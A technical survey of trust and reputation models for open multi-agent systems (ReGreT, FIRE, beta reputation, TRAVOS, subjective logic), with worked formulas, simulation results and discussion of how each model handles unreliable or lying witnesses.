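# Computational trust and reputation models in the AAMAS literature

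## What trust means between software agents, and how it is computed from experience

Computational trust and reputation models are formulas with which one software agent estimates how another will behave. The estimate is based on the agent's own past dealings and, in many models, on those that other agents report. Most of this work comes from research on multi-agent systems, in which programs each pursue goals for a person or a firm and have to deal with one another to reach them. Since about 2000, much of it has appeared in the proceedings, journal and trust workshops of AAMAS, the main conference on autonomous agents and multi-agent systems. *Computational trust and reputation models for open multi-agent systems* (Pinyol and Sabater-Mir, 2011) reviews the field and compares 25 models.

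The formulas are meant for open multi-agent systems, which agents with different owners can join and leave freely. *An integrated trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems* (Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt, 2006) draws three consequences from this openness. The agents are likely to be self-interested and may be unreliable, no agent can know everything about its surroundings because collecting that knowledge would take too much effort or be impossible, and no central authority can control all the agents. An agent buying a news feed for its owner therefore has to choose among providers it knows little about, and nobody can vouch for them or punish them. eBay deals with a similar problem among people by collecting every rating in one place and publishing a score. But agents with different owners may distrust such a central service and refuse to use it, so Huynh and colleagues want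 each agent to be able to compute trust itself.

### Trust, reputation and authentication

In most of this literature, trust is a probability, a definition that goes back to the sociologist Diego Gambetta. In the version that Huynh and colleagues adapted, agent *a*'s trust in agent *b* is the subjective probability *a* assigns to *b* performing a particular action, before *a* can monitor that action and in a context where it affects what *a* does. Because the probability is subjective, two agents with different histories can hold different values for the same *b* without either being mistaken. The definition applies only before *a* can monitor the action because an agent that can already watch it doesn't need to guess.

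The models below compute a probability, but what an agent should do with it depends on the stakes and the alternatives. *Trust and Reputation Systems* (Jøsang, 2007) illustrates this with a worn rope hanging from a third-floor window. People in a fire drill would refuse to climb down it, but in a real fire they would probably take the risk, even though their estimate of the rope's reliability has not changed.

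Reputation is a community's general opinion of an agent. Jøsang distinguishes it from trust with the sentences "I trust you because of your good reputation" and "I trust you despite your bad reputation". In the second, the speaker has private knowledge, usually from direct experience, that overrides the public view.

Authentication establishes who the other agent is. Conventional security uses it to protect a resource from its users, who log in or show a certificate and receive rights under a policy. Huynh and colleagues point out that here it is the user who needs protection from a bad provider. The user cannot learn from a valid certificate whether the news will arrive on time. Trust models still need authentication, because a record of past behaviour is useful only if it stays attached to the agent it describes.

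An agent can fail because it is unreliable or because it is malicious. A storage provider that loses one file in ten through bad disks and a provider that deletes one in ten on purpose have identical records, so any formula that counts outcomes will give both the same value. But the malicious provider can choose which file to delete, when, and for which customer. Many models assume that agents do not make such choices. *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence* (Wang, Hang and Singh, 2011) explicitly assumes that an agent's behaviour, though it may be complex, does not respond to rewards or sanctions or vary from partner to partner, which makes past behaviour a fair sample of future behaviour.

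A cognitive school objects to reducing trust to a single number. In *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000) treat trust as a set of beliefs about the other agent's competence, willingness and circumstances. They argue that the same overall probability can call for different decisions and remedies depending on which belief is weak.

The best-known models are numerical. Jordi Sabater and Carles Sierra presented ReGreT at a workshop in 2001 and at AAMAS in 2002. That same year, Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail presented the beta reputation system at an e-commerce conference. FIRE, by Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt, followed in 2004, with the full journal version in 2006. TRAVOS, a probabilistic model that also checks the accuracy of other agents' reports, appeared at AAMAS in 2005. *Σ-Mem* (2026), on a reliability memory for systems of language-model agents,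 still lists ReGreT, FIRE and TRAVOS as forerunners.

### Three formulas for direct trust

All of these models start from ratings. A rating is a number that one agent gives another for one aspect of one interaction. The agent that judges is the evaluator, and the agent that it judges is the target. Sabater and Sierra, in *REGRET*, give the example of a delivery due on 10 February that arrives on the 15th. The buyer might record −0.5 for the delivery date, on a scale from −1 (absolutely negative) to 1 (absolutely positive), and rate the quality of the goods separately. Another buyer might be ruined by the same five days and record something close to −1. From its stored ratings the evaluator computes a trust value, its estimate of how the target will perform next time. If it uses only ratings from its own interactions with the target, the result is direct trust. (FIRE's name for this is interaction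 trust, and the 2001 ReGreT paper's is subjective reputation.)

The obvious method is to average the ratings. It treats a deal from last year like one from this morning, though, and targets change. ReGreT therefore takes a weighted mean in which newer ratings count for more. If rating $W_i$ dates from time $t_i$ and the present is $t$, then

$$R=\frac{\sum_i f(t_i,t)\,W_i}{\sum_i f(t_i,t)},\qquad f(t_i,t)=\frac{t_i}{t}.$$

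FIRE keeps the weighted mean and replaces the weight. In FIRE a rating loses influence exponentially with its age:

$$\omega_i=e^{-(t-t_i)/\lambda}.$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets how quickly ratings lose weight as they age, and the designer picks it by hand for the application. To make a five-day-old rating count half as much as one from today, $\lambda$ must be $-5/\ln 0.5$, or about 7.2 days.

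The beta system comes from statistics. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, treat the target as a process with an unknown probability of producing a good outcome. Before any evidence, every value of that probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After $r$ good and $s$ bad outcomes, the updated belief about the probability follows a beta distribution, whose mean is

$$E=\frac{r+1}{r+s+2}.$$

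Seven good outcomes and one bad give 8/10, or 0.8, and an empty record gives 0.5. The 1 added to the numerator and the 2 added to the denominator act like one imaginary good deal and one imaginary bad deal in every target's record, and they keep a single success from producing a trust value of 1. The counts can be fractional, so an evaluator can enter a half-satisfactory deal as 0.5 good and 0.5 bad, or give a large transaction more weight than a small one. For targets whose behavior changes, Jøsang and Ismail add a forgetting factor between 0 and 1. The evaluator multiplies both old totals by this factor before adding each new report, so a factor of 1 keeps all past reports at full weight and a factor of 0 keeps only the latest.

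Suppose a target completes ten deals, at times 1 to 10. The first eight are good and the last two are bad. In ReGreT and FIRE, a good deal scores 1 and a bad one −1, and the evaluator judges the target at time 10.

ReGreT weights each deal in proportion to its time. The good deals weigh 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 and the bad ones 9 + 10 = 19, so the trust value is (36 − 19)/55, or about 0.31. In FIRE, with a half-life of 5, the good deals weigh about 3.92 in total and the bad ones 1.87, which gives about 0.35. The beta formula without forgetting gives 9/12, or 0.75, on a scale from 0 to 1, which corresponds to 0.5 on the other two models' scale. An unweighted average would be 0.6, so the recency weights roughly halve the target's trust value because its last two deals were bad.

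Now suppose the target is unchanged, but the same ten deals take place at times 101 to 110 and the evaluator judges the target at time 110.

| Model | Deals at times 1–10 | Deals at times 101–110 |
|---|---|---|
| ReGreT (−1 to 1) | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| FIRE, half-life 5 (−1 to 1) | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Beta, no forgetting (0 to 1) | 0.75 | 0.75 |

ReGreT's value nearly doubles. In the early run the newest deal weighs ten times as much as the oldest, but in the late run only 1.09 times as much, so the result moves back towards the plain average. Huynh and colleagues identified this flaw in an appendix. The current time $t$ appears in every weight and cancels out, so the normalised weights depend on when the clock started. In their example, two ratings made at times 1 and 2 have normalised weights of 1/3 and 2/3, a difference of 1/3. For ratings made at times 100 and 101, the difference falls to 1/201.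 (The appendix gives 1/10100, which doesn't match its own formula, but the error does not affect the argument.) Two evaluators with the same experience of the same target would therefore disagree merely because one had been running longer. Sabater and Sierra offered $t_i/t$ only as a simple example of a weighting function, so replacing it does not affect the rest of their model.

FIRE and the beta system use similar formulas when good deals count as 1 and bad ones as −1. Let $r$ and $s$ be the totals of good and bad deals after old deals have been discounted. FIRE's trust value is then $(r-s)/(r+s)$, and the beta value, moved to the same scale, is $(r-s)/(r+s+2)$. With the same half-life of five deals, the beta system gives 0.26 where FIRE gives 0.35. The whole difference comes from the beta system's two imaginary deals, which matter most when the record is short. After one good deal, FIRE's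 trust value is already 1, while the beta value on that scale is 1/3.

### How much evidence stands behind a trust value

FIRE can tolerate such a jump because it gives each trust value a reliability score, which measures how much confidence the value deserves based on how much evidence there is and how consistent that evidence is.

ReGreT computes reliability from two measures. The first rises from 0 to 1 as the number of ratings approaches what Sabater and Sierra call the intimate level, after which more ratings add nothing. The designer sets that level to suit how often agents in the system meet. The second measure is 1 minus the weighted average distance between the ratings and the trust value, so a target that always performs the same scores 1. The 2001 paper takes a weighted average of the two measures. A single rating has no spread, so it scores 1 on the second measure, and its reliability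 is about 0.58 if the intimate level is ten ratings and the weights are equal. The version of ReGreT that Huynh and colleagues describe multiplies the two measures instead, which gives about 0.16 for the same rating and seems much more reasonable.

FIRE also multiplies, but it uses the sum of the ratings' weights instead of their number, so reliability falls as a record ages while the trust value stays the same. If the ten deals above end at time 10 and the evaluator next looks at time 30, every weight has shrunk by a factor of 16, but the weighted mean is still 0.35. FIRE's spread measure is more lenient than intended. Huynh and colleagues describe it as running from 1 down to 0, but because they halve the average distance, it cannot fall below 0.5, even for a target that alternates between perfect and terrible.

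In the beta system the width of the distribution does this job, with no extra machinery. Wang and colleagues contrast one good outcome in two interactions with 100 good outcomes in 200. The mean is 0.5 in both cases. The variance of the distribution is

$$\frac{(r+1)(s+1)}{(r+s+2)^2\,(r+s+3)},$$

which gives a standard deviation of about 0.22 for the short record and about 0.035 for the long one. After two deals the target could be almost anything. After two hundred, the evaluator can be fairly sure that it is dealing with a coin-flipper.

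An agent's trust value and reliability don't by themselves determine whether it is the best partner to choose. Pinyol and Sabater-Mir give the example of choosing between an agent with a trust value of 0.6 and a reliability of 1, and another with a trust value of 0.8 and a reliability of 0.4. In ReGreT and FIRE, whatever part of the agent makes decisions has to make this choice.

### What a short memory buys and costs

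Sabater and Sierra tested how quickly their model, ReGreT, reacts when a target starts behaving badly. They repeated an experiment from the work on Sporas, an earlier centralised system for online marketplaces that also favours recent ratings. A seller joins a market and behaves well for 66 interactions, reaching a reputation of 2,400 on a scale from 0 to 3,000. It then commits fraud for 134 interactions, performing at a level of 720. The ratings come from 100 users and scatter around the true performance with a standard deviation of 300. ReGreT uses only the latest 20 ratings and weights them equally.

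When the seller began to cheat, its reputation fell quickly under ReGreT and Sporas, but not under the Amazon Auctions method, which averages all ratings ever received. If the ratings average 2,400 in the honest phase and 720 afterwards, the overall mean after all 200 interactions is still about 1,270, far above what the next buyer will get. ReGreT adapts quickly mostly because it uses only a window of recent ratings. About twenty interactions into the fraud, the window contains no honest deals. The newest rating in it then weighs only about 1.3 times as much as the oldest, so giving recent ratings more weight contributes little. The test was also fairly easy, because the seller changed its behaviour only once and the raters made errors but never lied.

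When old reports fade faster, a rating settles sooner but at a less extreme value. Jøsang and Ismail show this by giving the beta system 25 good reports and then 25 bad ones, with various forgetting factors. Without forgetting, the 25 bad reports only bring the target's rating back to neutral, but with a factor of 0.9, seven bad reports push it below neutral. That factor also limits the accumulated evidence to the equivalent of ten reports, so the rating stays below 11/12 on the scale from 0 to 1 even if the target has a flawless record of any length. The same limits apply in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), where language-model agents count the public events of a negotiation and ordinary code converts the counts, with a forgetting factor, into beta trust values that stay strictly between 1/12 and 11/12.

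Forgetting also makes the estimate less certain. When only ten reports' worth of evidence is kept, the standard deviation for a target that performs well half the time is about 0.14, however many deals have taken place. A full memory of 200 deals would reduce it to 0.035. Wang and colleagues describe choosing the factor as a trade-off between accuracy and evidence, and complain that programmers usually set it by hand. Their method adjusts the factor over time, giving the target's past less weight when it predicts present behavior poorly.

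Forgetting also works in the target's favour. Under a factor of 0.9, six good reports lift the target that has just collected 25 bad ones back above neutral. This is appropriate for an honest provider that has fixed its disks, but a con-man attack relies on the same effect. In this attack, the target cooperates until trust is high, cheats once, rebuilds its record and cheats again.

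## Reputation from groups, witnesses and references

The formulas for direct trust all require a record of earlier deals between the evaluator and the target. In a large system there often isn't one, and a new evaluator has no record of anybody. Learning by trial is slow. When Huynh and colleagues simulated a market with 100 providers, consumers that relied only on their own experience needed more than 100 deals to earn a reasonable return. Consumers that also read the providers' references earned more than that after only five deals. An evaluator facing a stranger therefore has to rely on what it knows about the stranger's group, or on what other agents have seen.

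### Judging an agent by its group

In the 2001 version of ReGreT, Sabater and Sierra assume that an agent inherits the reputation of its group until the evaluator knows it better. Let buyer $a$ belong to group $A$ and seller $b$ to group $B$. The buyer's opinion of the seller is a weighted sum of four terms:

$$SR_{a\to b}=\xi_{ab}R_{a\to b}+\xi_{aB}R_{a\to B}+\xi_{Ab}R_{A\to b}+\xi_{AB}R_{A\to B}.$$

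$R_{a\to b}$ is the buyer's direct trust in the seller, and $R_{a\to B}$ is its average direct trust in the members of the seller's group, $B$. $R_{A\to b}$ is the average opinion of the seller among members of the buyer's own group, $A$, and $R_{A\to B}$ is their average opinion of the seller's group. The four weights $\xi$ add up to 1. If the buyer knows which members of $B$ behave most like the seller, it can give them more weight in the averages. It can also give more weight to the more credible members of its own group.

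Suppose the buyer has never dealt with this seller but trusts the seller's group at 0.4. The buyer's colleagues rate the seller at −0.2 and the group at 0.3. Direct trust gets a weight of 0 because the buyer has none to include. If the other three ratings get weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, in that order, the result is 0.16 − 0.08 + 0.06 = 0.14. Sabater and Sierra let the agent change its weights over time but give no rule for this, so the designer has to decide how quickly to shift weight to direct trust.

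They tested the group idea in a simulated travel market with 36 travel agencies, nine for each of four tour operators. Agencies of two operators always delivered better trips than agreed, and agencies of the other two always delivered worse ones. In each of 45 rounds, the simulator picked three agencies at random, and each of four travellers booked with one of them. One traveller chose blindly and another chose knowing how every trip would turn out, which provided lower and upper benchmarks. The "novice" used only its direct trust in the agency. The "informed" traveller gave equal weight to its direct trust in the agency and its experience with all the operator's agencies.

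The informed traveller improved faster than the novice and came closer to the ceiling, as one would expect from the set-up. Each agency came up in fewer than four of the 45 rounds on average, so the novice rarely had a chance to use what it had learned about one. The informed traveller had to learn about only four operators, and the operator predicted the quality of a trip perfectly. A market in which some agencies were much better than their operator would be a harder test. Sabater and Sierra acknowledge that they fixed many parameters and need more experiments to establish how general the result is. The experiment supports inherited group reputation, but it provides no evidence about gossip, because both terms for the evaluator's own group had a weight of 0 and the travellers therefore exchanged no reports.

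### Separate reputations for separate tasks

Each of the four terms concerns a single aspect of a deal, such as the delivery date. For broader judgements, ReGreT has what Sabater and Sierra call an ontological dimension, a tree in which a general quality branches into specific ones. In their example, the weights for being a good seller are 0.2 for delivery date, 0.2 for price and 0.6 for product quality. A seller that scores −0.5 for delivery, 0.4 for price and 0.8 for quality gets −0.1 + 0.08 + 0.48 = 0.46. A buyer with a tight deadline might use weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 instead, which would give the same seller −0.06, so two evaluators can agree on every rating and still choose different partners.

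*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) returns to reputation by task in a proposal for markets where AI agents sell software work. It gives each agent a separate "reputation card" for each kind of task. In the paper's example, one agent has done 500 debugging tasks with a success rate of 92%, according to automated tests. A newer agent has done only 50 debugging tasks, at 88%, but also 30 security audits, at 85%, which experts reviewed by hand. A customer now needs an audit of a blockchain program that handles $10 million. If the customer pools all these tasks, the first agent scores higher, at 92% against about 87%, even though the security cards favour the second.

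Chishti and colleagues do not let success at one kind of task make up for inexperience at another, whereas in ReGreT's tree good quality can make up for late delivery. Within a card, they also give more weight to results that passed a rigorous check. The proposal is conceptual and includes no experiment. Splitting the record leaves less evidence on each card, so even an established agent has no reputation to draw on when it takes up a new kind of work. Chishti and colleagues leave open how newcomers should build a first reputation, but mention larger deposits and low-risk trial tasks as possible answers.

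### Witnesses, neighbours and roles

*Trust and reputation for agent societies* (Sabater i Mir, 2003), a doctoral thesis, presents the fuller version of ReGreT. It keeps the tree of aspects but replaces the group terms with three kinds of reputation. Witness reputation comes from the reports of other agents. Neighbourhood reputation comes from the agents that have links with the target. For example, if an agent that cooperates closely with the target sells good products, the evaluator uses a rule to infer that the target does too. System reputation comes from the target's role and organisation. For instance, agents of company A might share a table that gives every company B seller −0.8 for quality and every company B buyer −0.6 for paying on time. The evaluator uses a default value when nothing else is available.

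Asking every possible witness would use a lot of resources, and several might describe the same event. The evaluator therefore uses a graph of the relations among the witnesses to pick representatives from each connected cluster. It asks the agents whose removal would split the cluster or, if there are none, the agent with the most links.

The evaluator combines the results by weighting witness reputation first, then giving each further kind a share of the remaining weight equal to its reliability. Suppose witness, neighbourhood and system reputation have reliabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. Witness reputation gets a weight of 0.5, neighbourhood reputation gets 0.4 of the remaining half, or 0.2, and system reputation gets 0.3 of what is then left, or 0.09. The default value gets the last 0.21. Direct trust is weighted before all of these in the same way. If its reliability is 0.6, it makes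 up 60% of the final trust value and reputation makes up the other 40%. The 2001 paper lacked this rule, which moves weight to direct trust as the evaluator gains experience.

In the thesis, Sabater i Mir calls neighbourhood reputation a form of prejudice, because it means judging the target by the behaviour of others. Sabater i Mir defends it by arguing that agents will avoid cheats as partners if they know that others judge them by their partners.

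Huynh and colleagues make the more practical objection that most of these additions need a map of the relations between agents, and ReGreT does not specify how an agent would build one. Sabater i Mir's thesis confirms this. He treats the question as outside its scope and assumes that every agent already has such maps, though they may be incomplete or wrong. In the thesis's simulator, agents can detect only who trades with whom, and the experimenter has to enter the cooperative and competitive relations in a configuration file. Nobody could do that in an open system, and without the maps little of ReGreT is usable beyond direct trust.

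### FIRE's four sources

Huynh and colleagues designed FIRE so that an agent can use whichever of four sources of trust it has. One of these, interaction trust, is the direct trust described in the previous section.

Role-based trust comes from rules that the agent's owner writes. One sample rule sets the expected quality from ordinary sellers slightly below what was agreed, at −0.2, and has an influence of only 0.3. Another sets the expected quality from government sellers at the agreed level, 0, with an influence of 0.8. If both rules apply to a seller, the weighted mean is about −0.05. Like ReGreT's table of roles, these rules are only as accurate as the owner's knowledge of the market.

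For witness reputation, the evaluator has to find agents that have dealt with the target. FIRE uses a referral search adapted from earlier work by Bin Yu and Munindar Singh:

1. The evaluator asks the two acquaintances that seem most likely to know the target.
2. An acquaintance that has dealt with the target sends back its ratings.
3. An acquaintance that hasn't names two of its own acquaintances, and the evaluator asks those next.
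4. The search ends when the evaluator has enough witnesses or the chain of referrals reaches a length of five.

The designer can change both numbers. With two names at each of five steps, the evaluator reaches at most 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62 agents, so it can miss good witnesses in a large system. FIRE also needs a way to guess which acquaintances are likely to know the target. In the simulation, agents know their surroundings best, so the evaluator asks the acquaintances nearest to the target. Elsewhere, the designer has to find another way to choose them. Huynh and colleagues found a similar but more serious problem in ReGreT, which needs a map of who cooperates and competes with whom. Such a map is much harder to obtain than a list of acquaintances.

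With certified reputation, the target collects its own ratings. *Certified reputation* (Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt, 2006) is an AAMAS paper devoted to this source. After each deal, the target asks its partner for a signed rating, and it keeps the best ones. When a potential customer contacts it, the target presents these ratings, much as a job applicant presents references. The digital signature shows who wrote a rating and whether anyone has altered it. The evaluator doesn't have to search for anything, and a simulation with references ran about 15 times faster than one with witnesses.

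The drawback is that the target chooses which ratings to show. Suppose a provider has seven ratings of 0.5 and three of −1. Its true average is 0.05, but if it presents only the seven good ratings, its certified reputation is 0.5. The selection also distorts the reliability, because those seven ratings agree perfectly. Huynh and colleagues expect references to flatter the target, so they give certified reputation the lowest weight of the four sources. They also note that a partner may hesitate to write a bad reference, since the target will read it and may retaliate.

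### Combining the sources

Each source $K$ produces a trust value $T_K$ with a reliability $\rho_K$, and has a coefficient $W_K$ that the user sets. The overall trust value is

$$T=\frac{\sum_K W_K\,\rho_K\,T_K}{\sum_K W_K\,\rho_K}.$$

The default coefficients are 2 for interaction trust, 2 for role-based trust, 1 for witness reputation and 0.5 for certified reputation. A source with no information has a reliability of 0 and doesn't affect the result, so the same formula works for strangers.

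Suppose the witnesses rate a target at 0.2 with a reliability of 0.5, and its references rate it at 0.9 with a reliability of 0.8. Each source's weight is its coefficient times its reliability, which gives 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 for the witnesses and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for the references. The overall value is (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.9)/0.9, or about 0.51. The references raise it well above the witnesses' rating despite their low coefficient.

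The evaluator now has a few bad experiences with the target, which give a direct trust of −0.4 with a reliability of 0.6. This trust value has a weight of 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, so the overall value falls to (0.46 − 0.48)/2.1, or about −0.01.

FIRE's overall reliability is the sum of these weights divided by the sum of all four coefficients, 5.5. It rises from 0.16 to 0.38 after the bad deals, which makes sense insofar as the evaluator has more evidence. But the new evidence contradicts the references, and the formula makes no deduction for that because FIRE only measures disagreement within each source.

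Direct trust also counts for less in FIRE than in ReGreT. Once direct trust is fully reliable, a ReGreT evaluator ignores reputation. In FIRE, if all four sources are fully reliable, direct trust has 2/5.5 of the weight, or 36%. An experienced FIRE evaluator therefore still uses other agents' reports, which helps if those agents have seen something new but hurts if they are wrong.

### How much the extra sources help

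Huynh and colleagues tested FIRE in a simulated market with 10 good, 40 ordinary, 45 bad and 5 erratic providers. Each deal gave the consumer a utility between −10 and 10. One group of 500 consumers used FIRE, another used Sporas, the centralised system from the fraud experiment, and a third chose at random. Providers and consumers had locations on a sphere, and service got worse for consumers outside a provider's normal range, so honest consumers could rate the same provider differently. In another run, Huynh and colleagues compared the full FIRE model with a version that used only direct trust and witness reputation. The table gives the average utility at selected deals.

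| Consumers using | Deal 1 | Deal 2 | Deal 5 | Deal 8 | Deal 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sporas | 0.20 | 0.85 | 3.53 | 3.52 | 3.62 |
| FIRE, run against Sporas | −0.16 | 1.20 | 5.06 | 5.52 | 5.53 |
| Direct trust and witnesses only | −0.50 | −0.39 | 0.40 | 1.80 | 2.57 |
| FIRE, run against that version | 0.71 | 2.08 | 5.02 | 5.92 | 5.89 |

At the fifth deal, FIRE's consumers earned 5.06 and those with Sporas earned 3.53. Sporas was slightly ahead at the first deal, but by less than the difference in FIRE's own starting value between the two runs. After ten rounds, FIRE's consumers had only about three ratings for each judgement, while Sporas had almost 16. Huynh and colleagues attribute FIRE's overall lead to the extra weight it gives to a consumer's own experience, which matters in a market where service depends on location. Sporas gives everyone the same score for a provider, so this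 market suits FIRE.

FIRE's early lead over Sporas, a central system, seems to depend on certified references, the one source that the target selects for itself. With these references, consumers came close to 6 within eight deals. With only direct trust and witnesses, they had reached 2.57 after ten, which is less than Sporas achieved in a separate run.

In further experiments, Huynh and colleagues let the market change while the agents traded. In each round, some providers and consumers left and others replaced them, some moved, and some providers became better or worse or switched to a completely different type. Sporas coped well with turnover among consumers, because newcomers could use the central record at once. When providers switched type, that alone reduced it to the level of random choice. When all these changes occurred together, consumers using FIRE still earned between 4 and 5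 per deal, while those using Sporas did no better than consumers without a trust model. The changes were random, so the experiments did not test providers that build a good reputation before they start to cheat.

A new provider remains a problem because it has neither witnesses nor references. Huynh and colleagues suggest that it join a scheme that vouches for its members, as a car manufacturer does for authorised dealers, so that evaluators can apply a role-based rule to it.

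The more serious limit is that the 2006 paper assumes every agent will share its ratings and report them honestly. Agents may not be willing to share, because answering a stranger's query takes effort and brings the witness nothing. Huynh and colleagues leave it to users to arrange an agreement or pay for reports. They call the assumption of honesty unrealistic for an open system. Every reference in their simulation was true, even those the target had picked, so the results measure how quickly true ratings reach a stranger. In a real market, a bad provider could get a few friendly agents to sign perfect references without doing any work for them. The 2006 version of FIRE would discount those references only for their age, although *Trust and reputation in open multi-agent systems* (2006) adds a model of how credible each reporter is.

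## Reports that may be false

A witness can mislead an evaluator without lying. In FIRE's simulated market, for example, a nearby consumer could honestly praise a provider that would serve a distant consumer badly. A provider may also work harder for its most valuable customers. Jøsang adds that tastes differ. Everyone will rate a file with a virus as bad, but people disagree about films, and a formula that averages their ratings treats differences in taste as differences in the provider's reliability.

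Other witnesses have a reason to lie. Teacy, Patel and colleagues (2005), in *Coping with Inaccurate Reputation Sources*, expect a witness to overrate a target it cooperates with and underrate a competitor. An evaluator that only wants to predict its own next deal can give little weight to misleading reports, whether the witness is lying or is honest but has different needs. But a liar can choose when and whom to mislead, while an honest witness with different needs tends to be wrong in the same way each time, and its reports remain useful to agents with similar needs.

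### Discounting by trust in the source

Jøsang's subjective logic is a way to calculate with beliefs that rest on incomplete evidence. It expresses a belief as an "opinion" made up of four numbers: belief $b$, disbelief $d$, uncertainty $u$ and a base rate $a$. The first three add up to 1. The base rate is the probability that the agent would assume with no evidence at all, and the expected probability is $b+au$. Every opinion corresponds to a beta record of $r$ good and $s$ bad outcomes:

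$$b=\frac{r}{r+s+2},\qquad d=\frac{s}{r+s+2},\qquad u=\frac{2}{r+s+2}.$$

With a base rate of 1/2, the expected probability is the same as in the beta formula. Uncertainty is 1 when the record is empty and falls as evidence accumulates.

To use a report, the evaluator needs an opinion of the witness as an adviser. Jøsang separates this from trust in the witness as a provider: Alice may value Bob's advice about car mechanics without wanting Bob to repair her car. Let $b_1,d_1,u_1$ be the evaluator's opinion of the witness's advice, and $b_2,d_2,u_2$ the witness's opinion of the target. The discounted opinion is

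$$b=b_1b_2,\qquad d=b_1d_2,\qquad u=d_1+u_1+b_1u_2.$$

Suppose Bob has given Alice seven good pieces of advice and one bad one, so her opinion of his advice is (0.7, 0.1, 0.2). Bob has had 16 good deals and two bad ones with a mechanic, so his opinion of the mechanic is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and his expected probability is 0.85. Alice's discounted opinion of the mechanic is (0.56, 0.07, 0.37), and her expected probability is about 0.75. Converted back into counts, Bob's 18 deals count as about 3.4 for Alice. Even a million reported deals could not count as more than 4.7, because her doubts about Bob keep her uncertainty about the mechanic from falling below 0.3.

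If Alice distrusted Bob completely, his report would leave her with an uncertainty of 1, and she would not conclude the opposite of what he told her. Jøsang notes that she could suspect Bob of trying to trick her, but then she would have to consider several levels of deception. When several witnesses report, Alice can add up their discounted evidence, provided that each reports only first-hand experience. Otherwise, she may count the same deals twice.

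Discounting requires the evaluator to have a sound opinion of the witness, and that opinion must apply to the report in question. A newcomer has no such opinion of anybody, so discounting reduces every report it receives to uncertainty. If Bob has given good advice about every mechanic except his brother, discounting gives his praise for his brother the same weight as his other reports.

### Discarding reports far from the majority

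An evaluator that knows nothing about the witnesses can compare their reports with one another. In 2004 Whitby, Jøsang and Indulska added a filter that does this to the beta system. The filter pools all the reports into one score. For each witness, it then calculates the range of scores that the witness's own report makes plausible. If the pooled score falls outside that range, the filter drops the witness, recalculates the score and checks the remaining witnesses again.

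Suppose a target performs well in 20% of its deals. Five witnesses have each dealt with it ten times. The honest ones report two good deals and eight bad ones, while the liars report ten good deals. The filter ignores the most extreme 1% at each end of a witness's range.

| Witnesses | Pooled score | Witnesses dropped | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 honest, 2 lying | 0.52 | both liars | 0.22 |
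| 2 honest, 3 lying | 0.67 | both honest witnesses | 0.97 |

With one more liar, the filter removes the only accurate reports and produces a much worse score than plain pooling would. Teacy and colleagues point out that liars can easily be in the majority when a target is new. If nobody has dealt with it yet, the only agents with anything to report are those with a reason to lie. One party can also create a majority by running many fake identities. Even without liars, the filter can discard reports from a minority that the target treats differently, and an evaluator in that minority then loses the reports it most needs.

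### Scoring witnesses by their record

TRAVOS, the model that Teacy and colleagues presented, judges each witness by how well its earlier reports predicted the evaluator's own deals. It works in five steps:

1. The evaluator computes direct trust from its own good and bad deals with the target, using the beta formula.
2. It computes its confidence, which is the probability that the target's true success rate lies within a chosen margin of that trust value. With four good deals, three bad ones and a margin of 0.1, the confidence is about 0.45.
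3. If the confidence is below a preset minimum, the evaluator asks witnesses how many good and bad deals they have had with the target.
4. It estimates how likely each report is to be accurate, given the witness's record.
5. It shrinks each report according to that estimate, adds what is left to its own counts and recomputes the trust value.

In the fourth step, the evaluator divides the scale from 0 to 1 into, say, five equal intervals. If a witness's report implies a success rate of 0.7, the evaluator looks up its own past deals with targets that this witness had rated between 0.6 and 0.8. If 14 of 20 such deals succeeded, the beta distribution for that record has 69% of its probability between 0.6 and 0.8, so the report's estimated accuracy is 0.69. If only four had succeeded, the accuracy would be close to 0. A witness without a record gets 0.2, the width of the interval.

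The fifth step pulls the report towards a state of no information, in which every success rate is equally likely. If the report has mean $E$, standard deviation $\sigma$ and accuracy $\rho$, the adjusted values are

$$\bar E=0.5+\rho(E-0.5),\qquad \bar\sigma=\sigma_0+\rho(\sigma-\sigma_0),$$

where $\sigma_0$, about 0.289, is the standard deviation with no information. The evaluator then converts these values back into counts. Teacy and colleagues adjust the standard deviation because a liar could otherwise swamp the other witnesses by claiming an enormous number of deals. With an accuracy of 0.69, a report of six good deals and two bad ones is worth about 3.8 deals. A report of 699 good and 299 bad, which has the same mean, is worth only about 20. From an unknown witness, it would be worth about 1.5.

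Teacy and colleagues compared TRAVOS with the beta system and its majority filter in a simulated market of 101 providers, whose true success rates ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. A consumer with no experience of the providers had to estimate all these rates from the reports of 20 witnesses. All, half or none of the witnesses were accurate. In some runs the inaccurate witnesses added random noise to their reports, and in others they lied by reporting 1 minus the rate they had observed. Each set-up ran for 50 independent episodes, with up to 200 past interactions between the consumer and each witness.

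When some or all of the witnesses lied, TRAVOS's average error was never higher than the beta system's. TRAVOS's error fell as the consumer gained experience with the witnesses, while the beta system's stayed the same because its filter does not learn from past reports. When half the witnesses lied, both models did better than a consumer that always guessed 0.5, which gives an average error of about 0.25. When all of them lied, both did worse than that guess, although TRAVOS's error was smaller. The beta system had a small advantage only when every witness was noisy and the consumer had fewer than ten past interactions with each.

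In another test, the consumer also dealt with the providers directly. When half the witnesses lied and the consumer had only ten past interactions with each, adding reputation temporarily made its estimates worse than those from direct trust alone. With 20 interactions, this problem disappeared. TRAVOS therefore needs a fairly long record of each witness before it can safely use reports when many witnesses lie. The simulated liars also lied in every report, which made them easy to learn about. TRAVOS assumes that behaviour does not change over time, which Teacy and colleagues call unsafe. A witness that has long been honest can therefore tell several lies before its score falls much.

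ReGreT and FIRE gained similar defences in their designers' doctoral theses. Sabater i Mir's thesis gives the evaluator two ways to judge a witness. If the evaluator has enough reliable evidence about the witness's past reports, it compares those reports with its own direct trust. Otherwise it uses rules about social relations, such as giving little credibility to a witness that cooperates closely with the target. These rules give a newcomer some protection, but only if it has ReGreT's map of relations.

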